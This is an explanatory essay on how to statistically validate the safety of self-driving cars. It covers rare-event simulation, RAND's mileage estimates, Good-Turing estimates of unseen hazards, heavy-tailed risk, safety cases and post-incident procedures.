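Engineers can use importance sampling, which means testing rare, dangerous states more often than they occur and then correcting the overall failure rate for the oversampling. Suppose one lane loss in 10,000 happens on a sharp, icy bend. A random sample of 3,000 losses has a 74% chance of containing no such case. If the team instead runs half of its 3,000 trials on icy bends and 150 of those 1,500 trials fail, the failure rate there is 10%. Because these bends account for one lane loss in 10,000, they add one failure per 100,000 lane losses to the overall rate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous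 Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used an adaptive form of importance sampling in a simulator that can test a complete driving system, including its learned perception. The correction depends on knowing how common icy bends are, and it cannot account for a hazard missing from the simulator.

The same statistics give very long distances when applied to fatal crashes on public roads. RAND, an American research institute, puts the human fatality rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on RAND's study, says self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Injuries are easier to measure because they are more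 common. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

These calculations all exclude unknown hazardous scenarios, but the known ones give some indication of how many remain. If new causes of lane loss keep appearing at the same rate after a fleet has driven millions of kilometres, there are probably many more. Once nearly every loss has a familiar cause, few future losses are likely to have an unfamiliar one.

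Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimate, which Good published in 1953. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a fleet records 1,000 lane losses in 1 million km, and 20 causes occur only once, the Good-Turing estimate is 20/1,000, so about 2% of future losses will have a cause the fleet has not recorded before. At one loss per 1,000 km, that is a new cause about every 50,000 km.

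If the fallback fails for half of the new causes, they produce one hazard per 100,000 km. The basic fault tree, which included none of these causes, predicted the same rate for all lane losses combined.

The estimate depends on how engineers sort the events. Glare may occur 200 times as a single cause, but if engineers divide it by the sun's height, the road surface and the type of camera, many of the categories may occur only once, and the estimate rises. The count also leaves out losses that the software did not detect. The estimate holds only if the next stretch of driving is like the last, which is doubtful when a company enters a new city or the first snow falls. A novelty monitor could help collect the events, but engineers would first have to remove its false alarms.

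Koopman's two numerical examples show why the number of kinds matters. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the company drives 1 billion test miles and fixes everything it finds. The Good-Turing figures apply the estimate above to his examples:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
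| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Practically all | 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Practically none | About 990 |
| Good-Turing chance that the next surprise is new | Practically zero | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

In the second case, a billion miles of driving and about a thousand repairs make the car only 1% better. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very rare events together make up a large part of the total. Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving cars and fixing each failure that occurs. Cars would also have to recognise situations they weren't trained for and remain safe in them.

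The numbers are illustrations, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A company with good records could check which case its own fleet resembles by counting the kinds of surprise it has seen only once. There would be almost none in the first case, while in the second almost every kind would have been seen only once.

However, we have reason to expect a heavy tail. Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian waiting to cross, but a person holding a loose one may be a road worker who wants traffic to stay stopped. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, so a dataset could include many examples of each object but none of a person holding a loose sign.

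Koopman argues that companies already rely on remote assistants because they cannot train for every rare situation. Remote assistance works only if four conditions hold: the car detects that it needs help, the assistant understands the scene, the assistant has the time and means to resolve it, and the assistant makes no mistake that the car cannot catch. In a fault tree, remote assistance is another fallback. If each condition holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the fallback still fails in about 4% of cases.

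### Accumulated miles or a structured argument

The best argument for accumulating road miles is that the road contains things nobody thought to test. Koopman objects that simulators and test tracks cover only situations somebody has chosen. Road driving also tests the whole system at once, with real dirt on its sensors and real people in its path.

But past miles become weaker evidence when the car or its surroundings change. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that every software update may invalidate previous experience. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers 5.6 million miles in a week. If the company updated the software weekly and counted only miles driven with the current version, it would never come near 275 million. It could count miles from earlier versions too, but only by assuming that no update made the car worse.

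Two 1993 works from aerospace, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, showed that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the RAND researchers' later paper cites neither.

A safety case starts from reasons to believe that the car is safe and attaches evidence to each. Part of one for lane loss might look like this:

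| Claim | Evidence | Field result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The car responds before it uses up its margin in the lane | Injected lane losses on straights and bends | The car crosses a line before it begins to slow down |
| The fallback works when glare blinds the camera | Tests with real glare and a separate position sensor | Both fail in the same event |
| The policy recovers from up to 2 m off centre | The recovery curve, with the number of trials at each point | The car fails to return from 1 m |
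| New causes of lane loss are rare | The number of causes seen only once | New causes appear faster than the estimate predicts |

Its main weakness is that a persuasive argument can rest on a false assumption. A team that overlooked glare could make no arithmetic errors in reaching the figure of one hazard per 100,000 km and still be wrong by a factor of 50. The people who write the argument often work for the company that wants to launch, so an independent reviewer should look for such assumptions.

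A driving record and a safety case are more useful together than separately. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* suggests asking how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from the many precautions taken before the car was built. Suppose a design is either good, with one serious failure per billion miles, or bad, with one per 10 million. If the safety case justifies 90% confidence that the design is good, 30 million miles without a failure raise that to 99.4%. If it justifies only 50%, the same miles raise confidence to 95%, and the design is still more than eight times as likely to be bad as it would be with the stronger case.

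Targeted tests provide most of the useful evidence about how a car behaves after leaving its lane, because this rarely happens in ordinary driving, while 20 hours of simulation can produce it 12,000 times. Road miles are better for checking whether those tests missed something. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when many rare hazards together make up much of the risk, finding enough of the unknown ones before launch may be too expensive for a company, however well it has dealt with the known ones. The paper therefore treats monitoring after launch as essential, which makes the company's response to each incident part of the evidence for safety.

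### After an incident

An incident on the road shows that some part of the safety case may be wrong, even if nobody was hurt. Koopman argues that companies should act the first time an unusual case appears, rather than wait for an embarrassing news story. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Limit the exposure. The company keeps its cars away from the road, weather or speed involved until it understands the problem.
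2. Find the false claim. Engineers decide whether detection, the response, the fallback or the operating limits failed, and check whether one cause affected several of them.
3. Correct the numbers. They add the cause to the failure-mode table and recalculate the fault tree with the rate seen on the road.
4. Test variations. They recreate the incident with other speeds, positions and lighting, and keep some versions out of the training data to check that the policy has not merely memorised the rest.
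5. Approve the change again. They repeat the older tests too, because retraining can damage behaviour that used to work.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the same cycle, from collecting field data to retraining, validating, approving and redeploying the system. The retraining step can fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and he suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior hard to remove.

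The case should stay open after a fix, as Waymo's recalls over closed lanes show. The company issued the second recall five months after it had finished updating its cars for the first. Suppose cars entered closed lanes once per 100,000 km before an update. The company would need about 300,000 km without another entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 3 million km to show that it had fallen tenfold. The cars would have to encounter closed lanes as often as before over that distance, so a fleet that has stopped driving on motorways cannot collect that evidence there.
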